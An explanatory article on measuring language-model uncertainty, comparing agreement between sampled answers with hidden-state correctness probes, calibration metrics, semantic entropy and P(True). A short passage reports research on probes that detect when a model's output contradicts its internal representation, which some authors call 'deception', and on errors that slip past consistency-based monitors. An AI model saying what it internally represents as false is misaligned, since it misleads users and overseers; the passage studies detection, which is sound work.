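# Disagreement between output consistency and internal uncertainty in language models

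## Two kinds of evidence about a model's confidence

A large language model answers questions by predicting text, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. People who need to know how far to trust an answer therefore look for signs of the model's confidence. They can ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answer changes, or they can examine the numbers it computes while producing its answer.

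These two kinds of evidence can disagree. Output consistency is how often a model gives answers with the same meaning when someone samples the same question repeatedly. Internal uncertainty is doubt about the answer, as estimated from the model's token probabilities or hidden states. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers "Sydney" every time. (The capital is Canberra.) A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input, gives that answer a 40% chance of being right. Output consistency is then as high as it can be, but internal uncertainty, as estimated from the hidden states, is also high.

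### From a question to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show why these probabilities are enough to answer questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" is likely.

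Between the text and the probabilities sits a stack of layers. The model starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer adds something to each vector, drawing partly on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is a hidden state. A model with seven billion parameters might have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. At the top of the stack, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, the model projects the final hidden state onto its vocabulary. This gives one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

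$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it should give the same answer on every run, and repeating it provides no evidence about the model's confidence.

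Temperature matters a great deal to anyone counting repeated answers. Say the logits for "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" are 5, 3 and 1, each city is a single token, and all other tokens are negligible:

| Temperature | Probability of "Sydney" | Chance of "Sydney" ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 83% |
| 1 | 87% | 24% |
| 2 | 67% | 2% |

The logits are the same in every row. "Ten out of ten" is hard to interpret until one knows the temperature.

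The answer probability is an answer's probability under the model's output distribution, here 87% at temperature 1. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

A probe uses the model's hidden states rather than its logits. It usually takes the hidden state at the last token of the answer, in one layer, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and passes it through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a sum of about −0.4 becomes 40%. In a correctness probe, the weights are fitted to answers that people or programs have marked right or wrong.

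The 87% and the 40% come from the same stack of layers, but the first estimates how likely a piece of text is to come next, and the second estimates how likely a finished answer is to be true. The most likely continuation can easily be an answer that is probably wrong. The probe also usually reads a later position, after "Sydney" is already in the text.

### Where the measurements came from

The main measurements date from 2022 and 2023. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models can predict their own correctness. The researchers had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability of the "True" option as a confidence score. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. This worked well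 on trivia, the subject of the training, but much less well on some other tasks. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) instead measured uncertainty from a model's outputs. Its measure, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread, so alternating between "Paris" and "It's Paris" counts as a difference in wording, not uncertainty about the answer. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell fed two models about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics and trained a classifier on the hidden states. On topics left out of its training, the classifier labelled 71% of sentences correctly for one model and 83% for the other. It remains a standard baseline and is included in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026). Researchers disagree about what it detects, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that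 representations of truth inside models rely on superficial resemblance.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated or measured confidence and how often its answers are correct. A confidence reading of 40% is useful as a probability only if about 40% of the answers with that reading are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

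$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have a confidence of 90%, and 45 of those (75%) are right. The other forty have a confidence of 60%, and 20 of those (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, where 0 would be perfect. The result depends somewhat on the bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) uses ten bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

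AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If a model gives three right answers with confidences of 95%, 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones with 80% and 60%, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in every pair except the one where it has 80% and the right answer has 70%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

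A score can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. If a score gives 99% to each of 60 right answers and 95% to each of 40 wrong ones, its AUROC is a perfect 1, and a cut-off at 97% would catch every error. But the average confidence is 97.4% when only 60% of the answers are right, which gives an ECE of 0.374. If the score instead gives 60% to all 100 answers, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it doesn't help find the errors.

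Ranking quality and calibration can also vary separately in real scores. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a score that combines answer probability with agreement between samples, using a small Llama model. Its AUROC was almost identical on trivia questions (0.841) and reading comprehension (0.844), but its ECE was 0.167 on the first and 0.062 on the second. On school mathematics problems, answer probability alone had a higher AUROC than the combined score (0.838 against 0.786) but also a higher ECE (0.104 against 0.081). The ECE figures need some caution because neither score was originally a probability. The researchers clipped the raw values and stretched them to fit between 0 and 1, so ECE partly reflects their choice of scale. Stretching doesn't affect AUROC because it preserves the order of the scores.

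Probes have the same problem. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences that one of the models had written itself. The best-performing version had an AUROC of 0.76 but labelled only 64% of the sentences correctly with the cut-off at 50%. It rated roughly 70% of the sentences true, although only about half were. Raising the cut-off to about 88%, a value they picked using part of the data, increased accuracy on the rest to 71%. A raw 40% from a probe therefore can't be read as a 40% chance without further checks, and the Sydney example assumes that someone has checked the probe's calibration on similar questions.

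The main complication with token probabilities is post-training, which turns a base model (one that only continues text) into an assistant. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of one 12-billion-parameter model from 0.017 to 0.264. The base models in that study made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors on 22,267 factual queries, whereas the post-trained models often gave fabricated answers probabilities of 95% or more. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated than base models, whatever the chat format.

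A higher temperature may lower such probabilities to a reasonable average, but it can do little to separate a fabricated answer at 97% from a correct one at 97%. Post-training of this kind should also make samples agree more often, since a model that puts 97% on one answer will nearly always repeat it, so agreement between a chat model's samples is probably weaker evidence than the same agreement from a base model.

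### The four combinations

Crossing output consistency with internal confidence gives four cases, here with the probe as the internal measure:

| | High internal confidence | Low internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent output** | The model answers "Canberra" ten times and the probe reads 95%, which usually means a right answer, though a wrong answer with these readings would get past both measures. | The model answers "Sydney" ten times and the probe reads 40%, so the samples agree on an answer that the hidden states mark as doubtful. |
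| **Inconsistent output** | The model names a different city each time and the probe reads 95% for each, as can happen when a question has many right answers ("Name a city in Australia"). | The model switches between "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" and the probe reads low for all of them, so both measures point to a guess. |

How often a model appears consistent but doubtful depends on the internal measure of doubt. If token probabilities replace the probe, this case is close to impossible at temperature 1, because an answer with a probability of 40% would come up in all ten samples only about once in 10,000 sets. When it does seem to happen, the measurement is the likely cause. The answer may have many possible wordings, so that each has a low probability even though the meaning has a high one, or the samples may come from a lower temperature than the one used to calculate the probability.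 For example, if "Sydney" has a probability of 40% and sixty other answers have 1% each at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises "Sydney" to 96%, and ten identical answers become more likely than not.

A probe has no such arithmetic link to the samples, which makes its disagreements with them both more interesting and harder to interpret.

### Why the consistent but doubtful case matters

Many methods for catching errors treat agreement between samples as a sign that the answer is right. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis. A monitor based on it would give the best possible score to a wrong answer such as "Sydney" if the model repeated it in every sample. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues,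 2024) presents semantic entropy as a way to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and states that the method does not help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods detect self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample (fifteen samples in their tests, at temperature 0.5). They mixed these errors with right answers. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these mixtures, about the same as guessing or worse. The selection explains part of this result, because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible spread by definition, while some right answers vary. Correctness probes trained and tested on the same question set scored between 0.75 and 0.86. The probes did better on inconsistent errors,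 but they still distinguished self-consistent errors from right answers better than chance. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors and about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors were ones that agreement can't catch.

Observers can also read too much into the probe. A reading of 40% does not show that the model is lying when it answers "Sydney" ten times. A lie contradicts what the model believes, and 40% is far from a belief that the answer is false. "Sydney" could even be the model's best guess, if the remaining 60% were spread over several other cities.

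In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied such mismatches in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and found that most occurred where either the output or the probe was uncertain. They call a confident wrong output with an unsure probe "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for wrong answers that change from sample to sample, which "Sydney" does not. Liu and colleagues reserve "deception", which they put in quotation marks, for cases where the output is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. In the Sydney example, this would require a probe reading of perhaps 2% instead of 40%. They regard this pattern as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

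## Measuring the spread of a model's answers from samples and token probabilities

The measured consistency of a model's answers depends on the number of samples, the sampling temperature, and which answers count as the same. A careless choice of any of these can produce agreement that the model's token probabilities don't support.

### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues ask the model for a one-sentence answer and measure the spread across ten answers sampled at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They then sample an eleventh at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and grade only that one as right or wrong. Grading a separate answer hardly matters when the ten agree, but when they differ, the graded answer may not be the most common of the ten.

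The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. A language model judges this with the question included, since "Paris" on its own isn't a complete statement. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier for this step and measured its accuracy against hand labels as 92.7% on trivia answers and 95.5% on reading comprehension.

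Agreement is then the share of samples in the largest group. Semantic entropy also takes account of how the remaining samples are spread:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia come out like this:

| Answer | Times given | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 4 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
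| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

Suppose ten sampled answers fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers in each. Agreement is 60%, and the semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90, on a scale from 0 (all ten alike) to 2.30 (ten different meanings). Counting distinct strings instead of meanings would give 1.28, and the extra 0.38 would reflect only the choice between "Sydney" and "It's Sydney". Entropy can also distinguish cases with the same agreement. When seven of the ten answers share a meaning, agreement is 70%, but entropy is 0.61 if the other three share a second meaning and 0.94 if they all differ.

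Anyone with access to token probabilities can use them in place of the counts. One adds up the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" 50%, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy over strings is 0.94, and over meanings it is 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues found that the counts and the probabilities detect errors about equally well. (The formula in the 2023 paper averages the log probabilities of the groups without weighting them, so its values aren't on the same scale as those from 2024.)

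The program can separate answers that mean the same thing or group answers that don't. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some samples said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998, and the program put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a related difficulty with "queen elizabeth ii" and "queen elizabeth", where the longer answer entails the shorter one but not the reverse. They also note that the entailment judgements aren't perfectly transitive. The program may match A with B and B with C but not A with C, and then the groups can depend on the order of the samples.

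Grouping answers too leniently is a worse error than grouping them too strictly for someone looking for consistent but doubtful answers, because it makes real disagreement look like unanimity. It is also fairly easy to catch by reading through the supposedly unanimous sets.

Exact matching is enough to group answers that are numbers or option letters. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five samples per prompt at temperature 0.7, for 130 prompts on each of four models, and computed the entropy of the extracted answers. This entropy detected errors with an AUROC between 0.64 (GPT-4o) and 0.80 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). They report that semantic entropy did no better, but they also grouped answers by exact match when computing it, so the two measures were bound to perform nearly the same. Five samples allow only seven possible entropy values, and every unanimous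 set has an entropy of zero whether its answer is right or wrong.

### What the samples miss

Ten samples may not include every answer the model would give. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the count-based entropy from small samples with a reference value that used 100 samples and their token probabilities. At typical sample sizes, the count-based entropy was too low on average. They also calculated that ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four, under a simple statistical model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare.

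McCabe and colleagues borrow their correction from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen exactly once to estimate how many a survey missed. If $f_1$ meanings appear once among $n$ samples, the estimated coverage is $1 - f_1/n$. In the Sydney example, only "Melbourne" appears once, so the estimated coverage is 90%, and the estimated number of meanings is 3/0.9, or about 3.3 instead of 3. They combine this with a second estimate based on the strength of entailment between answers. The combination had a lower squared error than plain counting for all 20 model-dataset pairs, often by a large margin. For one seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

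The ecological correction does not change the entropy estimate for unanimous samples. If all ten answers mean the same thing, no meaning appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the entropy stays at zero.

Token probabilities could show how much the samples missed, but rescaling discards that information. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues illustrate this with five sampled answers to a question about a coronation march. The answers have a total probability of 80% in one scenario and 40% in the other, where each is half as likely. Rescaling makes the two scenarios identical, so semantic entropy is 1.07 in both, although in the second the model would usually give an answer that isn't in the sample. Their alternative measure keeps the missing probability and spreads it over all possible answers, so it is higher in the second scenario. It's worth adding up the unscaled probabilities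 of the distinct sampled answers even without their method. A low total for ten samples that agree suggests the problems with wording or settings described earlier.

### Scores from token probabilities

Sequence probability is the answer probability of one exact wording, and it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer gets 73% and a twelve-token answer gets 28%. Length normalisation removes this effect by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 90% for both answers:

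$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)^{1/N}$$

The normalised score can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney." in seven tokens, with 40% for "Sydney" and 99% for each of the others. The sequence probability is 38%, close to the 40% for "Sydney", but the length-normalised score is 87%. Kuhn and colleagues found that normalisation made a large difference on a dataset with both long and short answers but none on trivia, where the answers are a few words at most. They and Farquhar and colleagues both say that normalisation has little theoretical justification.

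First-token probability avoids the length problem by using only one position. It works well for yes/no questions and option letters. It fails when the reply opens with a word like "The", which may have a probability of 99% whatever answer follows. It also fails when rival answers begin with the same token. If a model's probability is split between "George V" and "George VI", the first token "George" could still have a probability near 100%.

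At any single position there is also a choice of what to compute. The margin is the probability of the top token minus that of the runner-up. Token entropy applies the entropy formula to the whole distribution over the next token. The two can rank the same pair of cases in opposite orders:

| Measure | 80% for one token, 20% for another | 80% for one token, 1% for each of twenty others |
|---|---|---|
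| Top-token probability | 80% | 80% |
| Margin | 60 points | 79 points |
| Token entropy | 0.50 | 1.10 |

The case with twenty rival tokens looks more confident by the margin and less confident by token entropy. Neither measure is wrong, but anyone claiming that "the logits show doubt" needs to specify which one they used. If the twenty rivals are different ways to begin the same answer, the higher entropy doesn't reflect doubt about the answer. Kuhn and colleagues tried a margin score on free-form questions and found that it didn't predict accuracy well.

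All of these scores apply to strings, so they treat different wordings of the same answer as different answers, which is the problem semantic entropy was meant to solve. Kadavath and colleagues avoided it by listing the possible answers in the prompt with a letter for each, so that the model answers with one token. Their large base models were well calibrated in this format. They wouldn't expect calibrated probabilities without the list, because the probability of an answer would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

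### P(True)

P(True) also comes from a token probability. Kadavath and colleagues obtain it by asking a model whether a proposed answer is true, so the token responds to that question instead of the original one. P(True) measures the model's judgement of its own answer and, like a probe reading, can't be calculated from agreement or sequence probability.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and typically lay near 50%. Kadavath and colleagues improved it by adding twenty graded examples and by showing the model five of its own samples under the heading "brainstormed ideas". But showing the samples makes P(True) harder to compare with output consistency. If all five are "Sydney", the prompt contains evidence of consistency, so the score is no longer a separate measurement. The version without samples is better for that comparison, even though it's the weaker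 detector.

P(True)'s performance varies a lot between studies. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.698 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for the entropy of ungrouped answers. More recent models do better on trivia. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), the single-answer form of P(True) had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.89 for five Qwen models, but 0.74 and 0.79 for two Gemma models.

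Cao and colleagues propose listing the groups of sampled answers as options in a multiple-choice question, adding "None of the above", and measuring the probability the model gives each letter. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from Google searches, this achieved an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.785 for P(True). The AUROC fell to 0.741 when they listed the raw samples without merging those that meant the same thing, because equivalent options split the probability between them. The method is less useful when all the samples agree, because the only options are then that answer and "None of the above", which makes the question much like P(True). Kadavath and colleagues also found that their models were biased against choosing a "none of the above" option. If newer models have the same bias, it would inflate confidence in the answers that a model always repeats.

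### How far agreement and answer probability can differ

If a model answers a question with one of two single tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, each sample at temperature 1 is a random draw with those probabilities. The share of samples that agree on an answer therefore estimates that answer's probability, just as the share of heads in ten tosses estimates a coin's bias. The samples add noise and contain no information about the model that isn't already in the logits.

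If a model's top answer has a probability of 0.8, all ten samples will give that answer with a probability of $0.8^{10}$, so about 11% of such questions will look perfectly consistent by chance. In a large set of questions, this sampling noise alone produces many apparent disagreements between samples and token probabilities.

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 4 to 1 up to 16 to 1. The top answer's share becomes 94%, and ten samples all agree on it 55% of the time. Truncation can remove the remaining disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues use nucleus sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. At temperature 1, that set includes both answers. At temperature 0.5, the top answer exceeds 90% by itself, so the other answer is discarded if the software applies the temperature before truncation (the usual order). The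 chance that all ten samples give the top answer then rises from 11% to 100% with the same model.

Unanimous samples also limit how probable a rival answer could be. If an answer has probability $q$, then $k$ independent samples all give it with probability $q^k$. The smallest $q$ consistent with unanimous samples at 95% confidence satisfies $q^k = 0.05$. For fifteen samples, this is 82%, so a rival could have a probability of up to 18% at the temperature used. If that temperature was 0.5, taking the square root of the odds converts them to temperature 1, where the rival's probability could be up to 32%.

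| Samples, all alike | Largest rival at temperature 1, if sampled at 1 | Largest rival at temperature 1, if sampled at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 48% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 15 | 18% | 32% |
| 50 | 6% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 15% |

Tan and colleagues defined self-consistent errors using fifteen samples at temperature 0.5. Under that definition, a model can count as always giving the same answer while its token probabilities put nearly a third of the total on something else. The last column assumes a single rival answer, but many unlikely rivals could together hold more probability, as sixty did in the earlier example. The square-root step also works only for one-token answers, because in a longer answer the temperature applies separately at each token.

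If the answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first, agreement and answer probability can differ only because of the sampling settings or the sample size. With longer answers, they can also differ because the same answer can be worded in different ways. The cleanest way to rule out the sampling settings is to sample at temperature 1 without truncation. If the samples already exist, their temperature and truncation can be applied to the logits, and agreement can be compared with the resulting probabilities.

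People have good reasons not to sample at temperature 1. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5, where the samples were more accurate than at 1 and still varied enough to be useful. But the best temperature for detecting errors isn't necessarily the one that makes agreement between samples comparable with answer probability.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write a chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the final token probability measures. The model predicts its answer from text that includes this reasoning. The reasoning has often already named the answer, in which case the model does little more than copy it.

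Suppose ten chains end in an answer, eight with "Sydney" and two with "Canberra", and in each case the model gives the final answer 99%. Someone who looks at any single run sees near-certainty. The model's overall probability for "Sydney" is an average over the chains it might have written:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

Averaged over these ten chains $r$, the probability of "Sydney" is 79%. The remaining uncertainty of about 20% now arises earlier, where the chains diverge, instead of at the final token. Agreement between chains reflects this uncertainty, which the final token probability misses, so agreement is the better estimate of answer probability for models that reason first.

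Reasoning can easily produce confident final tokens together with inconsistent answers. At matched settings, it can't produce consistent answers with unconfident final tokens, because agreement between the answers still estimates the average of the final token probabilities. That second pattern can appear when the token probability comes from a direct answer and the samples come from runs with reasoning. But those are effectively two different ways of answering, and only switching reasoning on and off can show what the chain contributed.

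*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares agreement with and without step-by-step reasoning, using 50 samples per question at temperature 1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. For OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, average agreement was 80% without reasoning and 79% when prompts told the model to reason step by step. But among questions where at least 80% of the samples agreed, the share of wrong majority answers fell from 39% to 28% with reasoning, so high agreement was better evidence of a right answer when the model had reasoned first. The study doesn't cover models trained to reason.

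### Rewording the question and reordering the options

Repeated sampling varies the random draws but keeps the prompt fixed. A model could assign 99% probability to "Sydney" under one phrasing of a question and 99% to "Canberra" under another, and resampling either prompt would show almost perfect consistency. Rewording the question tests whether the answer stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter. To isolate the effect of wording, one can use greedy decoding on several paraphrases, so that any change in the answer must come from the prompt.

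Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, apply this idea to confidence scores. They ask whether a score stays the same when the prompt changes but the answer doesn't (robustness), whether it stays the same across answers with the same meaning (stability), and whether it changes between answers with different meanings (sensitivity). Most of the ten scoring methods they tested across eleven models were robust and stable but did poorly on sensitivity, so a score might be much the same for "Sydney" as for "Canberra".

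A simulation shows why the usual metrics don't reveal whether a confidence score depends on the answer or only on the question's difficulty. It assigned a random difficulty to each of 100,000 questions and compared several scores, including one based on difficulty alone. That score had an expected calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would look excellent in a paper, even though it gives every possible answer to a question the same confidence. A low score for an answer the model repeats might therefore mean only that the question is hard. Scoring a rival answer to the same question is a simple way to check.

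This problem also occurs in multiple-choice questions, where a model's samples can agree on a letter because of its position. If a model always picks B, its samples stay unanimous when one rotates four options through all four positions. But the model chooses each option in exactly one rotation, so agreement on content is 25%, the lowest it can be.

The order of the options affects real models' answers. Ding gave 48 GPQA questions to gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1 with the options in their original order and in two random orders, taking 50 samples each time. The smaller model's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of questions, and the larger model's for 56%. Both chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an unbiased choice. The smaller model's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% under shuffling, though with so few questions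 the confidence intervals overlap. Some of this instability could be chance, because a model evenly split between two options can give different majority answers in two sets of 50 samples. The avoidance of D is harder to explain by chance, and more samples wouldn't remove it. Fifty unanimous samples can limit another answer's probability to 6%, but only for the option order used.

Position effects are probably smaller in the strongest current models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that both scale and longer reasoning reduced it considerably. But researchers can most easily examine the logits and hidden states of small open models, so position bias probably affects much of the research on internal uncertainty.

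*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) separates the effect of option order from random variation between samples. It presents each question with the options in four rotations, draws five samples per rotation, and estimates how much more the model's stated confidence varies between rotations than the variation within them would explain. The same method works for answers. If the samples agree within each rotation but differ between rotations, the model is consistently choosing a position rather than an answer.

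### Questions with several right answers

The measures so far treat variation as a bad sign, but this makes sense only if the question has one right answer. Kadavath and colleagues mention a counterexample from Owain Evans: asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, although ten samples would probably contain nine or ten different answers.

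Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, work out when entropy does indicate ignorance. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, $p$, with the true distribution of answers, $p^*$, and split the total uncertainty in two:

$$\text{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The cross-entropy on the left is the total uncertainty. $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true answers, which measures how ambiguous the question is and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and is treated as the model's ignorance.

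If there is only one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the ignorance is $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. High entropy then guarantees ignorance. For example, if no answer has more than 40% of the probability, neither does the right one, so the ignorance is at least $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92.

Low entropy comes with no such guarantee. If a model gives 95% to one answer, its ignorance is 0.05 when that answer is right and at least 3.0 when it is wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove only that the second case must be rare if the model's average loss is low and it often makes confident predictions. This result holds across many questions, so a model can still make self-consistent errors on individual ones, even when they are unambiguous.

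When a question may have several right answers, both inferences fail. Whatever the model's distribution, the true distribution could be identical to it, making the ignorance zero. Or the only right answer could be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With $K$ possible answers, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the ignorance is at least $\ln K$. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no function of it can distinguish them, including any score that uses only the spread of answers.

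Tomov and colleagues tested whether uncertainty measures can detect a model's ignorance when a question has several correct answers. They estimated the true answer distributions from how often facts appear together in Wikipedia. For a question about an essential component of the fire triangle, the estimate was 36% fuel, 35% heat and 29% oxygen. A model that reproduced these shares would have an entropy of 1.1 nats but no ignorance. On trivia with single answers, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 across six models at ranking questions by ignorance, on a scale that works like AUROC. On two sets of ambiguous questions, it scored only 0.52 to 0.67, and sequence probability did about as badly, at 0.49 to 0.64.

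This definition of ignorance is stricter than most users would want. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, yet it counts as highly ignorant because it never mentions heat or fuel. Entropy predicts this kind of ignorance at close to chance, but it may be more useful for catching wrong answers to ambiguous questions. The impossibility argument still applies to that task in a weaker form, because an even split between three cities looks the same whether all three are acceptable or none is. Anyone using spread as a sign of doubt has to establish separately how many answers the question allows, either by choosing questions with a single answer or by grading each group of sampled answers.

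## Measuring uncertainty from hidden states with probes

A correctness probe is trained on answers already graded as right or wrong, so it can in principle distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one, which agreement and semantic entropy cannot do. Its output therefore depends on which answers it was trained on and who graded them.

### Building a correctness probe

To train a probe, one first records the model's answers to a few thousand questions with known answers. The model should get a fair share of them wrong, since the probe needs examples of both right and wrong answers. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used question sets of moderate difficulty for this reason. It also avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess counts as a right answer. Its probes performed fairly well with 160 training questions, and 2,560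 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

The next step is to label each answer as right or wrong. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as right if it contains an accepted answer as a substring. This takes little compute, but it would accept "Sydney, not Canberra" when the correct answer is "Canberra". For longer answers, researchers often have another language model compare the answer with a reference.

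The next step is to choose which token's hidden state to use. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large harbour city", the last token comes well after the answer, "Sydney". Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a language model to find the exact answer within each response and took the hidden state at the answer's last token. For a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 at the end of the response to 0.85 on trivia, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. The gain was much smaller for a Llama model on trivia (0.81 to 0.83).

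Averaging the hidden states over the whole response removes the need to locate the answer within it. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to compare this kind of design choice. They report a prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as one discards the most doubtful ones (0 is chance and 1 is the best possible order). When the probes were tested on the task they were trained on, averaging scored 0.58 and using the last response token scored 0.57. When the probes were trained on a different task, averaging scored 0.25 and the last token 0.09.

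The choice of layer also matters most on unfamiliar data. In the same study, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 and last-layer probes 0.52 on familiar data, but after training on a different task they scored 0.25 and −0.05. Hidden states near the output are mostly used to predict the next token, which may be only a comma after "Sydney". One should choose the layer using validation data separate from both the training and the test questions.

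Logistic regression then fits the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, which turn the hidden state $h$ into a probability that the answer is right:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

It chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and the last term keeps the weights small. With 4,096 weights and only 1,800 training answers, a probe without that term could usually fit the training labels perfectly even if they were random. Good performance on the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe works.

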